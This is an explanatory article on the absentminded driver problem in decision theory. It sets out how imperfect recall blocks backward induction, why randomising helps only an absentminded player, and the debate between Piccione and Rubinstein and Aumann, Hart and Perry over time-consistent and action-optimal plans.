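# The absentminded driver problem, and why imperfect recall blocks backward induction in sequential bargaining

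## What is the absentminded driver problem?

The absentminded driver is a problem in decision theory and game theory about a person who has to act more than once but cannot remember what he has already done. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) devised it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* to illustrate how much of the usual theory of rational planning depends on the planner's memory. A man wants to leave a highway at the second exit. He cannot tell the exits apart, and when he reaches one he does not remember whether he has already passed another.

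The driver's best plan takes a few lines of arithmetic to work out. Piccione and Rubinstein argued that the plan looks wrong to him once he is on the road, but Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency. Game theorists routinely solve games with several stages by starting at the end and reasoning back to the beginning. This method, called backward induction, fails for the driver and can fail in the same way for a bargainer who has lost count of the rounds before a deadline.

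### The story and its tree

Late at night, the driver sits in a bar and plans his trip home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which he values at 0, and the second leads home, which he values at 4. If he passes both, he cannot turn back and must spend the night at a motel at the end of the highway, which he values at 1. He is absentminded and knows it. Piccione and Rubinstein note that the story is more realistic if the second intersection is replaced by the 17th. They also assume that he has no outside help in keeping track, so he cannot mark the dashboard each time he passes an exit.

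The numbers are payoffs in the sense of expected utility theory. They measure how much the driver wants each outcome, and he judges a plan with uncertain outcomes by its probability-weighted average payoff. He would therefore be indifferent between the motel for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of getting home and a three-in-four chance of ending up in the disastrous area.

Game theorists draw such a situation as a tree. Each point where someone must choose is a node, each available action is a branch leading out of it, and each ending has a payoff. The driver's tree has two decision nodes and three endings. At the first intersection, one branch leads to the disastrous area and the other to the second intersection. There, one branch leads home and the other to the motel. The driver has no opponent, so this is a single-player game, which is called a decision problem. Nothing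 in the tree depends on luck.

The tree so far does not show what the driver knows, so the theory adds information sets. An information set is a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart and at which he must therefore follow the same rule. He knows which set he is in and may form beliefs about where he is within it. The same actions must be available at every point in a set, since a difference in the options would reveal his position. The absentminded driver has a single information set containing both intersections, whereas a driver who recognises the intersections has a separate information set for each.

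### A driver who remembers

Suppose the driver always knows where he is. He can use backward induction, which means solving a game by settling the last decision first and working back to the start, using each answer to settle the decision before it. He makes his last decision at the second intersection, where exiting brings 4 and continuing brings 1, so he exits. Reaching that intersection is therefore worth 4 to him. At the first intersection, exiting brings 0 and continuing is worth 4, so he continues, and he always gets home.

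The method works here because the second intersection is a decision of its own. The driver can ask what to do there without asking what he does anywhere else, and he is free to answer differently at the first. Once both intersections lie in one information set, he has no last decision to begin with, because any rule for the second intersection is also a rule for the first. (The general conditions under which backward induction works are more delicate than this example suggests.)

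### Perfect recall and its failures

A player has perfect recall if he always remembers what he knew and did earlier, and imperfect recall if he ever fails to. The distinction comes from the mathematician Harold Kuhn, who in 1953 made the tree the basic description of a game. Kuhn wrote that perfect recall means the rules allow each player "to remember everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices" (quoted in Battigalli and Generoso, 2021, *Information Flows and Memory in Games*).

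The modern definition of perfect recall can be checked on the game tree by comparing the player's experience at different decision points. His experience at a point is the ordered list of information sets he has passed through and actions he has taken, ending with his current information set. He has perfect recall if all points in the same information set have the same experience. The driver has only one information set, D. His experience is D at the first intersection and D, continue, D at the second, so remembering it would tell him where he was. Because these experiences differ even though both intersections are in D, he has imperfect recall.

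The driver's form of imperfect recall is called absentmindedness, which means that one path passes through the same information set more than once. Piccione and Rubinstein also give examples of imperfect recall without absentmindedness. In one, the decision maker learns the outcome of a chance event and later forgets it. In another, he forgets his own first move, like someone who chose a password and must now repeat it. That person still knows he is at the later stage, whereas the driver does not know which stage he is at. Kuhn's framework excluded absentmindedness, but Piccione and Rubinstein deliberately allowed it.

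Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, describe the difference in terms of counting. An absentminded player forgets both which actions he has taken and how many, so he would no longer be absentminded if he had a reliable count. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that all players know the number of moves so far. This assumption alone rules out absentmindedness, because two points on the same path always differ in that number.

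*Conditional Recall* (2025) draws on a 1999 result by Klaus Ritzberger that splits perfect recall into three independent requirements: a player remembers his past actions, he remembers what he has learned, and it is always clear what counts as past, present and future for him. The driver fails the third requirement because, when information sets are ordered by which can come before which, his only set comes before itself.

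### The best plan from the bar

The absentminded driver has one information set, so he can give himself only one instruction. He would need two to get home, "continue" at the first intersection and "exit" at the second. If he does not randomise, his best option is to always continue, which takes him to the motel and gives him 1. Exiting whenever he reaches an intersection gives him 0.

The driver does better if he can leave the choice at each intersection to chance. In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) gives him coins with different biases. Ideally he would toss a coin that favours continuing at the first intersection and one that favours exiting at the second, but he can't tell which intersection he is at, so he must use the same bias at any intersection he reaches.

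Let p be the probability that he continues at an intersection. He is certain to reach the first one. There he exits with probability 1 − p and gets 0. With probability p he goes on to the second, where he tosses again: he exits with probability 1 − p and gets 4, or continues with probability p and gets 1. His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is positive below p = 2/3 and negative above it, so the payoff is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. The plan "continue with probability 2/3" is planning-optimal, meaning that it is the best rule he can choose before the trip to follow at every intersection.

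| Probability of continuing (p) | Chance of disastrous area | Chance of home | Chance of motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The chance of getting home is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one in four when the driver decides by tossing a fair coin. The best plan is to continue more often than that, which slightly lowers his chance of getting home but makes him more likely to end up at the motel and less likely to end up in the disastrous area. Under this plan, he still ends up in the disastrous area one time in three.

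Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure the loss from forgetting as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by his payoff without it. For a driver who can randomise, this ratio is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. They prove that when a single player acts optimally, any such loss comes from absentmindedness or from chance moves in the tree. The driver's tree has no chance moves, so his whole loss comes from absentmindedness. By contrast, the person with the password also forgets, but his payoff doesn't fall because he can decide in advance always to use the better password.

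The problem has two standard versions, which differ in whether the driver can randomize, for example by tossing a coin. The best plan is worth 1 without randomization and 4/3 with it. Piccione and Rubinstein first tell the story without a coin. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they deny that a definition of rational behaviour must give the decision maker random devices, and they find the example just as puzzling without them.

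### Why a coin helps only an absentminded player

A driver who tosses a coin at every intersection uses a behavioural strategy, a rule that randomises afresh each time the player reaches an information set. A mixed strategy randomises once, at the start, to pick a complete plan with no further randomness.

A mixed strategy does not help the driver. Suppose he tosses a coin in the bar and commits himself with probability q to continuing at every intersection, and otherwise to exiting at every intersection. His expected payoff is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, which is never more than 1. Neither plan takes him home, so choosing between them at random cannot either. In general, the expected payoff from a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs from the plans it might pick, so it cannot exceed the highest of those payoffs, however much or little the player forgets.

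Tossing a coin at each intersection is different because the two tosses are independent. The same instruction can then lead the driver to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, which no fixed instruction can do.

The mathematician John Isbell showed in 1957 that only absentminded players can gain in this way, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove it again as their Proposition 1. Take a player who is not absentminded, and consider any one of his information sets. Each path through the tree crosses that set at most once. The probability of an action there therefore enters the probability of any ending at most once, as a simple factor. If b₁, b₂ and so on are the probabilities of the actions in the set, the expected payoff has the form

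b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + g,

where the g's do not depend on what the player does in that set. Shifting all the probability to the action with the largest g cannot lower the total. If the player repeats this step in every information set, he ends with a plan that involves no randomness and is at least as good as the one he started with. Finding the best such plan may still be laborious. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, point out that solving one-player games with imperfect recall is NP-hard even without absentmindedness, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases.

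The proof fails for the driver because it relies on the claim that each path crosses the information set at most once. The road to the motel crosses his information set twice, which produces the p² term, and an expected payoff with a squared term can peak between p = 0 and p = 1. More crossings produce higher powers of p. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example with three decision points in one information set. The payoff is 10 for continuing twice and then exiting, 1 for continuing three times, and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is p³ + 10p²(1 − p), which peaks at about 1.83 when p = 20/27, whereas the best fixed rule yields 1.

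The second half of Proposition 1 is a converse. For any tree with absentmindedness, one can choose the payoffs so that some behavioural strategy beats every fixed plan. To do this, one finds a path on which the player takes two different actions in the same information set, then assigns a payoff of 1 to the end of that path and 0 to every other ending. No fixed plan reaches the end of that path, but a behavioural strategy that gives every action some probability sometimes does. A small game in the 2020 paper by Gimbert and colleagues has this structure. If the player chooses one of the two actions with probability x, the expected payoff is x(1 − x), which is 0 for both fixed plans and 1/4 for a fair coin.

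The converse establishes only that randomizing helps under some payoffs, so an absentminded decision-maker does not always benefit from it. If the motel were worth 2 to the driver instead of 1, his expected payoff would be 4p − 2p². This increases until p = 1, so he would do best to always drive on.

By a theorem of Kuhn's, a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behavioural one that gives the same chance of every ending, and vice versa. Forgetting breaks this equivalence in both directions. The driver's coin toss is a behavioural strategy that achieves something no mixed strategy can. The person with the password needs a mixed strategy to use each password half the time and always repeat it correctly. He tosses once, between "left both times" and "right both times", because tossing separately at each stage would sometimes make him contradict himself. For a single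 player who cares only about expected payoffs, the password case makes no practical difference, since one of the two fixed plans is at least as good as the lottery. With several players it can matter a good deal. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell and Kuhn with showing that such a game may have no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, which means that for any set of such strategies, some player could gain by changing only his own.

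### What the forgetting stands for

An information set records that a player cannot tell two points apart, without recording why. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss three readings.

On the most obvious reading, the driver has lost a memory. At the 17th intersection, he does not recall whether he has passed the 16th. In Battigalli and Generoso's model of this, the driver receives the same message at every intersection, that he is at a crossing. Someone who kept the full record would have "crossing" at the first intersection and "crossing, drove on, crossing" at the second, and could tell them apart. The driver cannot, because he retains only the latest message. On this account, the situation gives him all the information he needs and the defect lies in his memory. Battigalli and Generoso use this point against Kuhn's wording, because it is unclear how the rules of a game could prevent a player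 from remembering what he did and saw. They would prefer to describe what the rules reveal separately from what a player retains, whereas information sets combine the two.

The driver might instead have a good memory but fail to draw the right inference from it. He may remember every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out that the one in front of him is the 17th. In that case, imperfect recall belongs to the study of bounded rationality, which deals with decision makers whose reasoning is limited.

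In the remaining interpretation, which comes from Isbell's 1957 work, the decision maker is an organisation rather than a forgetful person. Its agents share the same goal, act at different times and receive their instructions in advance. Together, these instructions form the strategy. Recall can fail because the agents cannot communicate, or because the organisation has to keep its instructions simple and so gives the same ones to agents who act in successive situations.

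Bridge partners win or lose together but may not freely tell each other what cards they hold. Gimbert and colleagues treat the pair as one player who keeps forgetting private information, and Tewolde and colleagues likewise describe a team with limited communication as a single "meta-player" with imperfect recall. A bridge partnership is not absentminded, though, because each partner knows which of the two he is and how far the play has gone.

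One can think of the driver as an organisation with a clerk at each intersection directing the car. Both clerks have the same instructions, and neither knows which intersection he is at. The second clerk acts only if the first has waved the car on. Head office faces the same calculation as the driver did in the bar, so it too should write "wave the car on with probability 2/3". A clerk who considers disobeying can change only what happens at his own intersection. It is much less clear whether a single driver, who may face the same choice again a few minutes later, should think of his decision in the same way, and much of the dispute about his behaviour on the road is about this question.

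## Why does the driver seem to want to change his plan?

The driver forgets which intersections he has passed, but he remembers the plan he made in the bar. When he reaches an intersection, he can use the plan to estimate where he is and then ask whether following it is still his best option. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that the plan no longer seems best, whether or not he can toss a coin to decide.

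### The paradox without a coin

A driver who cannot randomise does best to plan never to exit, which takes him to the motel and gives him 1. His plan takes him through each intersection once, so when he reaches an intersection, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. If he exits, he has an even chance of ending up in the disastrous area (0) or at home (4), so his expected payoff is 2. If he keeps to his plan, he is sure to get 1. Exiting therefore seems twice as good as the plan he chose earlier.

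If he acted on this reasoning, he would get 0. He can't tell the first intersection from the second, so he would reason the same way at the first, exit there, and end up in the disastrous area.

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that his reasoning becomes circular once he takes this into account. He arrived at the probability of 1/2 by assuming that he continues at the first intersection. If he is a driver who exits, he must be at the first intersection now, because he never gets past it. Exiting there brings 0 and continuing brings at least 1, so he should continue. But if he is a driver who continues, he may well be at the second intersection, and exiting looks better again. Whichever of the two fixed rules he assumes he follows, the other looks better.

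### The paradox with a coin

If the driver can randomize, his best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection. When he reaches an intersection, let α be the probability he assigns to its being the first. Suppose he then considers switching to a new plan of continuing with probability p at this intersection and any later one.

If he is at the first intersection, the whole trip is still ahead of him, and the new rule is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, he gets home with probability 1 − p and reaches the motel with probability p, so the rule is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is therefore

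α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

The slope of this expression is α(4 − 6p) − 3(1 − α), which simplifies to 7α − 3 − 6αp. Setting it to zero gives the best new rule:

p = (7α − 3)/(6α).

If α is below 3/7, this number is negative, and the driver should exit for certain. He thinks he is probably at the second intersection, so he has little reason to risk missing the turn for home.

The formula gives 2/3, the probability of continuing that he planned in the bar, only when α = 1, meaning he is certain that he is at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable, since a driver who continues two times out of three often reaches the second intersection.

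### Where the driver thinks he is

To find a more reasonable value of α, they imagine that the driver makes the same trip again and again. Over 900 trips with p = 2/3, he arrives at the first intersection 900 times and at the second about 600 times. Of his 1,500 arrivals, 900 are at the first intersection, so α is 3/5. In general, he arrives at the second intersection p times for every arrival at the first, which gives

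α = 1/(1 + p).

Under the frequency belief, each intersection's probability is proportional to how often the driver visits it over many trips. The probability of being at the first intersection is 1/2 for a driver who always continues, as in the version without a coin, and 2/3 for one who tosses a fair coin.

In any decision problem, the frequency belief for a given point is the probability of reaching it divided by the sum of the probabilities of reaching each point in the same information set. This looks like Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, and the two are the same when there is no absentmindedness. The driver's sum, however, is 1 + p, because a trip that passes both intersections counts twice. A sum greater than 1 cannot be the probability of any event, so Piccione and Rubinstein describe the similarity to Bayes' rule as only notational.

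Piccione and Rubinstein also derive the frequency belief by treating the time as unknown. Suppose the driver initially thinks it equally likely that this is the first or the second stage of the trip. The probability that it is the first stage and he is at the first intersection is 1/2, and the probability that it is the second stage and he has reached the second intersection is p/2. Given that he is at an intersection, the probability that it is the first is therefore 1/(1 + p). Piccione and Rubinstein think another kind of belief, which they call Z-consistent, is also reasonable, but the driver's difficulty arises with either.

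With α = 3/5, the best new rule is to continue with probability 1/3, half as often as he planned. Schwarz calculates that this rule has an expected payoff of 9/5, compared with 8/5 for the old one.

Even the figure for the old rule is odd, because the driver valued the same rule at 4/3 in the bar. Grove and Halpern, two of the critics Piccione and Rubinstein replied to, observed that before setting out he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but at the first intersection he would refuse it, even though he always knew he would get there.

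If the driver changed his rule, he would lose the whole benefit of the coin. He would also make the change at the first intersection, so he would continue with probability 1/3 at each intersection. Evaluated from the bar, that rule has an expected payoff of 1, which is no more than he can get without a coin.

### The only rule he would not revise

Piccione and Rubinstein generalize this check. They call a rule time-consistent if, at every information set the player can reach by following it, no other rule for the rest of the problem gives a higher expected payoff. The player calculates these payoffs using the frequency beliefs implied by the rule being tested.

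For the driver, this means the rule he has been following must also be the best one he could adopt now. Putting α = 1/(1 + p) into the formula for the best new rule gives 2/3 − p/2. A time-consistent rule must satisfy p = 2/3 − p/2, and the only solution is to continue with probability p = 4/9.

The table compares this with other rules. Both payoff columns show the payoff the driver expects at an intersection, given the belief that fits the rule he has followed so far.

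| Rule followed so far (p) | Belief that he is at the first intersection (α) | Payoff from keeping the rule | Best new rule | Payoff from the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.50 | 1/2 | 1.56 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 1.64 | 4/9 | 1.64 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.60 | 1/3 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 2.04 |

A driver who replaces 2/3 with 1/3 and then treats 1/3 as his established rule will want to change again, to 1/2. His next revisions are to 5/12 and 11/24, and later ones approach 4/9. The reasoning is circular, as in the first version, but with a coin it can stop at 4/9, a rule he would not want to change.

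The only rule that passes the test is not the best plan. Its expected payoff, calculated in the bar, is 4(4/9) − 3(4/9)² = 32/27, or about 1.19. That is a ninth less than the 4/3 he can get by continuing with probability 2/3, which is the only optimal rule but fails the test.

Schwarz objects that this calculation holds α fixed while the driver compares new rules. The driver would have chosen the same rule at the first intersection as he chooses now, so his belief about where he is should change with the rule he is considering. If α is 1/(1 + p) for each new rule, the expected payoff becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which reaches its maximum of about 1.67 at p ≈ 0.53. In defence of Piccione and Rubinstein, nothing the driver does now can affect whether he has already passed an intersection. But on either calculation, he would want to continue less often than he planned.

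Piccione and Rubinstein call their test "a very strong criterion". It assumes that a driver at the first intersection can commit to a rule for the second as well, which they concede is naive if he knows he may revise the rule again when he gets there. Aumann and colleagues reject this assumption.

With perfect recall, it does not matter what a player can commit to. A plan is then optimal if and only if it is time-consistent, and *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli 1997) explains why this test is unambiguous. If a plan fails it, the player can always find an improvement that changes her action at one information set and her later behaviour only in situations the old plan would never have led to. She will remember the change when she gets there, so we can expect her to act on it. But the driver's old plan could also have led him to the next intersection, and he will not remember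 the change when he reaches it.

### Whether the coin is to blame

Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which the decision maker seems to want to change his plan even though he may randomise and has no reason to. The trouble therefore does not come from lacking a coin or from having a best plan that depends on one. In the example, he chooses left or right up to three times. He cannot tell the first two occasions apart, and on the third he does not know how he got there. Three lefts pay 1, left followed by two rights pays 3, and everything else pays 0.

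If a is the probability of left on each of the first two occasions and b is the probability of left on the third, his expected payoff is a²b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − b). This reaches its maximum of 1 only if he always goes left. When he follows that plan and finds himself on one of the first two occasions, he thinks each equally likely. Going right from now on would give him 3 if this is the second occasion and 0 if it is the first, for an expected payoff of 1.5. He too wants to abandon the best plan, even though it is deterministic and randomising could not improve on it.

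### How this differs from ordinary time inconsistency

Long before this example, economists had studied people who fail to carry out their own plans. In work that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1956, the usual cause is a change in tastes. Someone sets an alarm for six because he wants to get up early, but at six he wants to sleep. In other cases, the person learns something partway through the plan, such as how a chance event turned out.

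The driver values the three endings exactly as he did in the bar, where he already knew for certain that he would come to an intersection. Since he made the plan, the only change is that he now has to carry it out. Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, likewise says that the decision maker receives no new information except that she has to act. Rabinowicz, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), says that the driver's evaluation changes because his circumstances have changed, although he expected this change all along.

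Other forms of forgetting can also make the best plan fail the test, but the reason is easier to see. In an example that Battigalli adapts from Piccione and Rubinstein, a woman has a prize of 2 and sees the result of a coin toss. She can keep the prize or gamble it by choosing left or right later, when she will have forgotten the toss. Left wins 5 if the toss was heads, right wins 6 if it was tails, and the wrong choice leaves her with nothing. Her best plan is to keep the prize after heads, gamble after tails, and always choose right if she gambles, which gives her (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average. But once she has seen heads, she would like to gamble and choose left, for 5. She wants to change her plan because she has learned the result of the toss, which she will later forget, whereas the driver has learned no such useful information.

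Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a player can have a reason to depart from the best plan only in problems like these two. If the player is not absentminded and never forgets what she knew about chance events, her plan is optimal if and only if it is time-consistent. The person who has to repeat a password meets both conditions, so he never has a reason to depart from the best plan.

### Two principles in conflict

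Piccione and Rubinstein consider the example a paradox because two plausible principles conflict in it. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it when the time comes to act, unless his information or preferences have changed. By this principle, the driver should do what he decided in the bar. The second is that a person should always maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs. By this principle, the driver should exit, or at least exit more often than he planned. With perfect recall, the two principles never conflict.

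In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein restate the conflict using a computer program that works out the rational rule for any problem like the driver's. The driver runs it at each intersection. After giving its answer, the program lets him type Y to carry out the answer, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some stated probability at each intersection he reaches. If the program does find the rational rule, it seems he should type Y whatever the alternative is.

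Suppose the program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3 and the driver believes that he would have typed Y at any earlier intersection. His α is then 3/5, and every alternative above 0 and below 2/3 has a higher expected payoff than the program's answer. The only answer he would never want to replace is the time-consistent rule of continuing with probability 4/9. It is easy to find other tests that this rule fails, and an obvious one is to compare the rules in the bar. The program also gives the driver a way of deciding now what he will do at the next intersection, which he may lack on an ordinary road.

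Piccione and Rubinstein do not recommend the 4/9 rule. In their original paper, they call committing to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", so they have no doubt about what the driver should do if he can bind himself before he leaves the bar. They have difficulty explaining why he should keep to the plan when he is free to reconsider it, and they take no firm view on this.

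Piccione and Rubinstein mention two possible ways out. One is to divide the driver into independent selves, each of whom decides at only one intersection. The other is to give up maximising expected payoff in cases like this one. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, a standard foundation for that practice, assumes that the facts a person is uncertain about do not depend on what he does. But the driver is uncertain whether he is at the second intersection, which depends on what he did at the first. After reading their critics' proposals, Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that they were "still confused" about how to resolve the paradox.

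## How do Aumann, Hart and Perry answer the paradox?

Aumann, Hart and Perry agree that the driver can think again when he reaches an intersection. They also use the frequency belief, so they agree with Piccione and Rubinstein about where he should think he is, but they disagree about what he is choosing. The driver who wanted to switch from 2/3 to 1/3 was choosing a rule for this intersection and any later one, but in their view he can choose only what to do at this one. Once he sees this, he no longer has a reason to abandon the plan he made in the bar.

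In the abstract of an early version of their paper, Aumann, Hart and Perry called Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis "unsound", which they softened to "questionable" in a December 1996 revision. Yet Piccione and Rubinstein had set out much the same idea in their original paper. They call it the modified multiself approach and say that discussions with Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson helped shape it. The two sides therefore agree on the calculations, but not on whether this approach is the only correct way to describe the driver's choice.

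### What the driver controls

Aumann, Hart and Perry start from the premise that a driver at an intersection "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection" (quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein's reply). If he is at the second intersection, he has already passed the first, and if he is at the first, he will have forgotten whatever he decides now by the time he reaches the second. They think he would need some kind of wizardry to control his action at the other intersection.

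They add that "whatever reasoning obtains at one [intersection] must obtain also at the other", and that the driver knows this. The intersections look the same to him and he reasons equally well at both, so he will reach the same conclusion at each.

Aumann and colleagues use these two premises at different steps. While the driver compares his options, he treats his behaviour at the other intersection as a fact he cannot alter. When he has an answer, he checks whether it matches the behaviour he assumed. If it doesn't, he has assumed something false about himself. Separating the steps avoids an apparent conflict between the premises, which arises because a driver who is bound to do the same thing at both intersections can seem to decide for both at once.

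In effect, the driver reasons like a clerk who directs the car at one intersection while a colleague directs it at the other. The colleague is actually the driver himself, a few minutes earlier or later. Piccione and Rubinstein call this colleague the driver's "twin-self".

Aumann and colleagues also hold that the driver can coordinate his actions only before he sets out. This makes no difference in the original example, but it matters in problems where more than one rule passes their test.

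### Testing a rule at one intersection

Suppose the driver continues with probability q at the other intersection and is considering continuing with probability p at this one. His frequency belief depends on q, so he assigns probability 1/(1 + q) to being at the first intersection and q/(1 + q) to being at the second.

If he is at the second, his choice of p is worth 4 − 3p, as before. If he is at the first, exiting brings 0, and continuing takes him to the second, where following q is worth 4 − 3q. Weighting the two cases by his belief gives an expected payoff of

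[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)]/(1 + q) = [p(4 − 6q) + 4q]/(1 + q).

This expression has no p² term because the driver is now choosing the bias of one coin toss instead of two. For a given q, the payoff is a straight line in p with slope (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). The line rises if q is below 2/3, so he should continue for certain, and falls if q is above 2/3, so he should exit for certain. It is flat only when q = 2/3.

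A rule is action-optimal if it is best at the intersection where the driver now is, given that he follows the same rule at the other one. Tossing a fair coin is not action-optimal, because a driver who expects to toss one at the other intersection should continue for certain at this one. The only action-optimal rule is to continue with probability 2/3, which is also the best plan.

| Probability of continuing at the other intersection (q) | Payoff from exiting here | Payoff from continuing here | Best action here |
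|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Continue |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2.50 | Continue |
| 4/9 | 1.23 | 2.15 | Continue |
| 2/3 | 1.60 | 1.60 | Either |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Exit |

The 4/9 rule, the only one that is time-consistent in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, fails here by a wide margin.

The apparent gain from changing the plan comes entirely from assuming that a switch made at the first intersection also applies at the second. When the driver imagined switching from 2/3 to 1/3 at this intersection and any later one, his expected payoff rose from 8/5 to 9/5. If he can switch only here, it stays at 8/5. The two calculations agree if he is at the second intersection, where switching gives him an expected payoff of 3, because no intersection follows. If he is at the first, switching at both intersections gives him 1, but switching only here gives him 2/3. He assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first,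 and 3/5 of that 1/3 difference is the 1/5 gain.

### Why toss the coin at all?

When q = 2/3, exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5, and so is any lottery between them. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an entry on an explanatory website, raises the question of how the driver then comes to choose 2/3, since he would expect to do just as well by exiting.

The second premise gives part of the answer. If indifference justified exiting for certain here, it would also justify exiting for certain at the other intersection. But then q would be 0, and the driver should continue. Continuing with probability 2/3 is the only rule that is still optimal when he knows he follows it at both intersections.

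Game theorists accept the same reasoning in ordinary games. Suppose two players each show one side of a penny, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal chances. If one player does this, the other loses nothing by choosing heads, but always choosing heads would give the first player a reason to change.

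This result shows only that the driver, at the intersection, finds no reason to depart from his plan. It gives him no new reason to prefer the plan to exiting. His reason for choosing 2/3 is still the one he had in the bar, that it gives him the highest expected payoff for the whole trip. Rabinowicz reaches a similar diagnosis by a different analysis in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*. He argues that the driver's changed evaluation only appears to give the driver a reason to go back on his plan.

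### Why the best plan always passes

The planning-optimal rule is also action-optimal here, and this is not a coincidence. The simplest general case has one information set with n decision points and two actions at each, continuing and exiting.

Let f(q) be the expected payoff, before the start, of continuing with probability q at every point. Now suppose that the player could raise the probability of continuing slightly at point i alone. This would matter only if he reached that point, which happens with probability πᵢ. Let Cᵢ be his expected payoff from continuing at point i and Eᵢ his expected payoff from exiting there, if he follows q everywhere else. For each unit of added probability, his payoff in advance changes by πᵢ(Cᵢ − Eᵢ). A change in q is a change at all the points at once, so the slope of the planning payoff is the sum of these effects:

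f′(q) = π₁(C₁ − E₁) + … + πₙ(Cₙ − Eₙ).

Next, consider the player when he has reached one of the points without knowing which. Under the frequency belief, he gives point i a probability of πᵢ/V, where V = π₁ + … + πₙ is the expected number of visits to the information set. If he continues with probability p here and q everywhere else, his expected payoff is the sum over all the points of

(πᵢ/V)[pCᵢ + (1 − p)Eᵢ].

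As p rises, this changes at the rate

[π₁(C₁ − E₁) + … + πₙ(Cₙ − Eₙ)]/V = f′(q)/V.

The slope of the action payoff is the slope of the planning payoff divided by the expected number of visits. For the driver, the planning slope is 4 − 6q and the expected number of visits is 1 + q, which gives the slope found above.

Since V is positive, the two slopes have the same sign. If the best plan has a q strictly between 0 and 1, the planning payoff is flat at that point, so the action payoff is flat too and no other action does better. If the best plan is always to continue, the planning payoff cannot be falling as q reaches 1, so the action payoff does not fall as p rises, and continuing is a best action. The same argument in reverse applies if the best plan is always to exit. Every planning-optimal rule is therefore action-optimal.

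Piccione and Rubinstein prove this for decision problems with any number of information sets and actions in Proposition 3 of their original paper. The result also resolves their example with three choices between left and right, in which the player who planned always to go left was tempted to go right from then on. If he can change only his present choice, going right gives him 0 at either of the first two choices. At the first, any path that begins with right gives 0. At the second, he will still go left at the end, and left, right, left also gives 0. Departing from the plan would lower his payoff by 1, so in this example he strictly prefers to follow it.

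The proof depends on the frequency belief, because its weights πᵢ/V make the two slopes proportional. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the best plan fails the test under their other candidate, the Z-consistent belief, which keeps each complete route's original probability and divides it equally among the decision points on that route. A driver who follows the 2/3 rule would then assign probability 2/3, instead of 3/5, to being at the first intersection. Exiting would be worth 4/3 to him and continuing 5/3, so he would want to continue with certainty. Anyone who accepts this answer must therefore also accept a view about what the driver should believe.

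### Why the trip seems worth more on the road

Even if the driver has no reason to change his plan, he values it at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 at an intersection. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) explain this kind of increase with an example in which nobody has to choose a route.

A car exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. Its passenger cannot control it, tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one. At the start, his probability that the car will pass both is 1/4. At an intersection, he thinks he is twice as likely to be at the first as at the second, so this probability becomes (2/3)(1/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/3. He knew from the start that he would reach an intersection, so he learns nothing new by reaching one.

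Suppose someone offers the driver a lottery ticket for $30 at the start and again at each intersection. The ticket pays $100 if the car passes both intersections. At the start, buying it would lose him $5 on average, so he refuses. At an intersection, he expects to gain $3.33, so he accepts.

Aumann and colleagues address this apparent inconsistency by working out what the passenger gets if he buys at every intersection. Half the time the car exits at the first intersection, and he has one worthless ticket. A quarter of the time it exits at the second, and he has two worthless tickets. In the remaining quarter he has two winning tickets, which bring him $200 for $60. On average he gains $5 a trip. A ticket is a bad purchase at the first intersection, as it is at the start, but a good one at the second. Because the passenger can't tell the two intersections apart, he does better to buy at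 both than at neither. Dividing the $5 gain per trip by the expected 1.5 intersections visited gives the $3.33 he expects to gain from each purchase.

He would have planned at the start to buy at the intersections, and he still wants to when he gets there. But the value of a ticket bought now changes, because a ticket bought at the start is like one bought by a passenger who knows he is at the first intersection.

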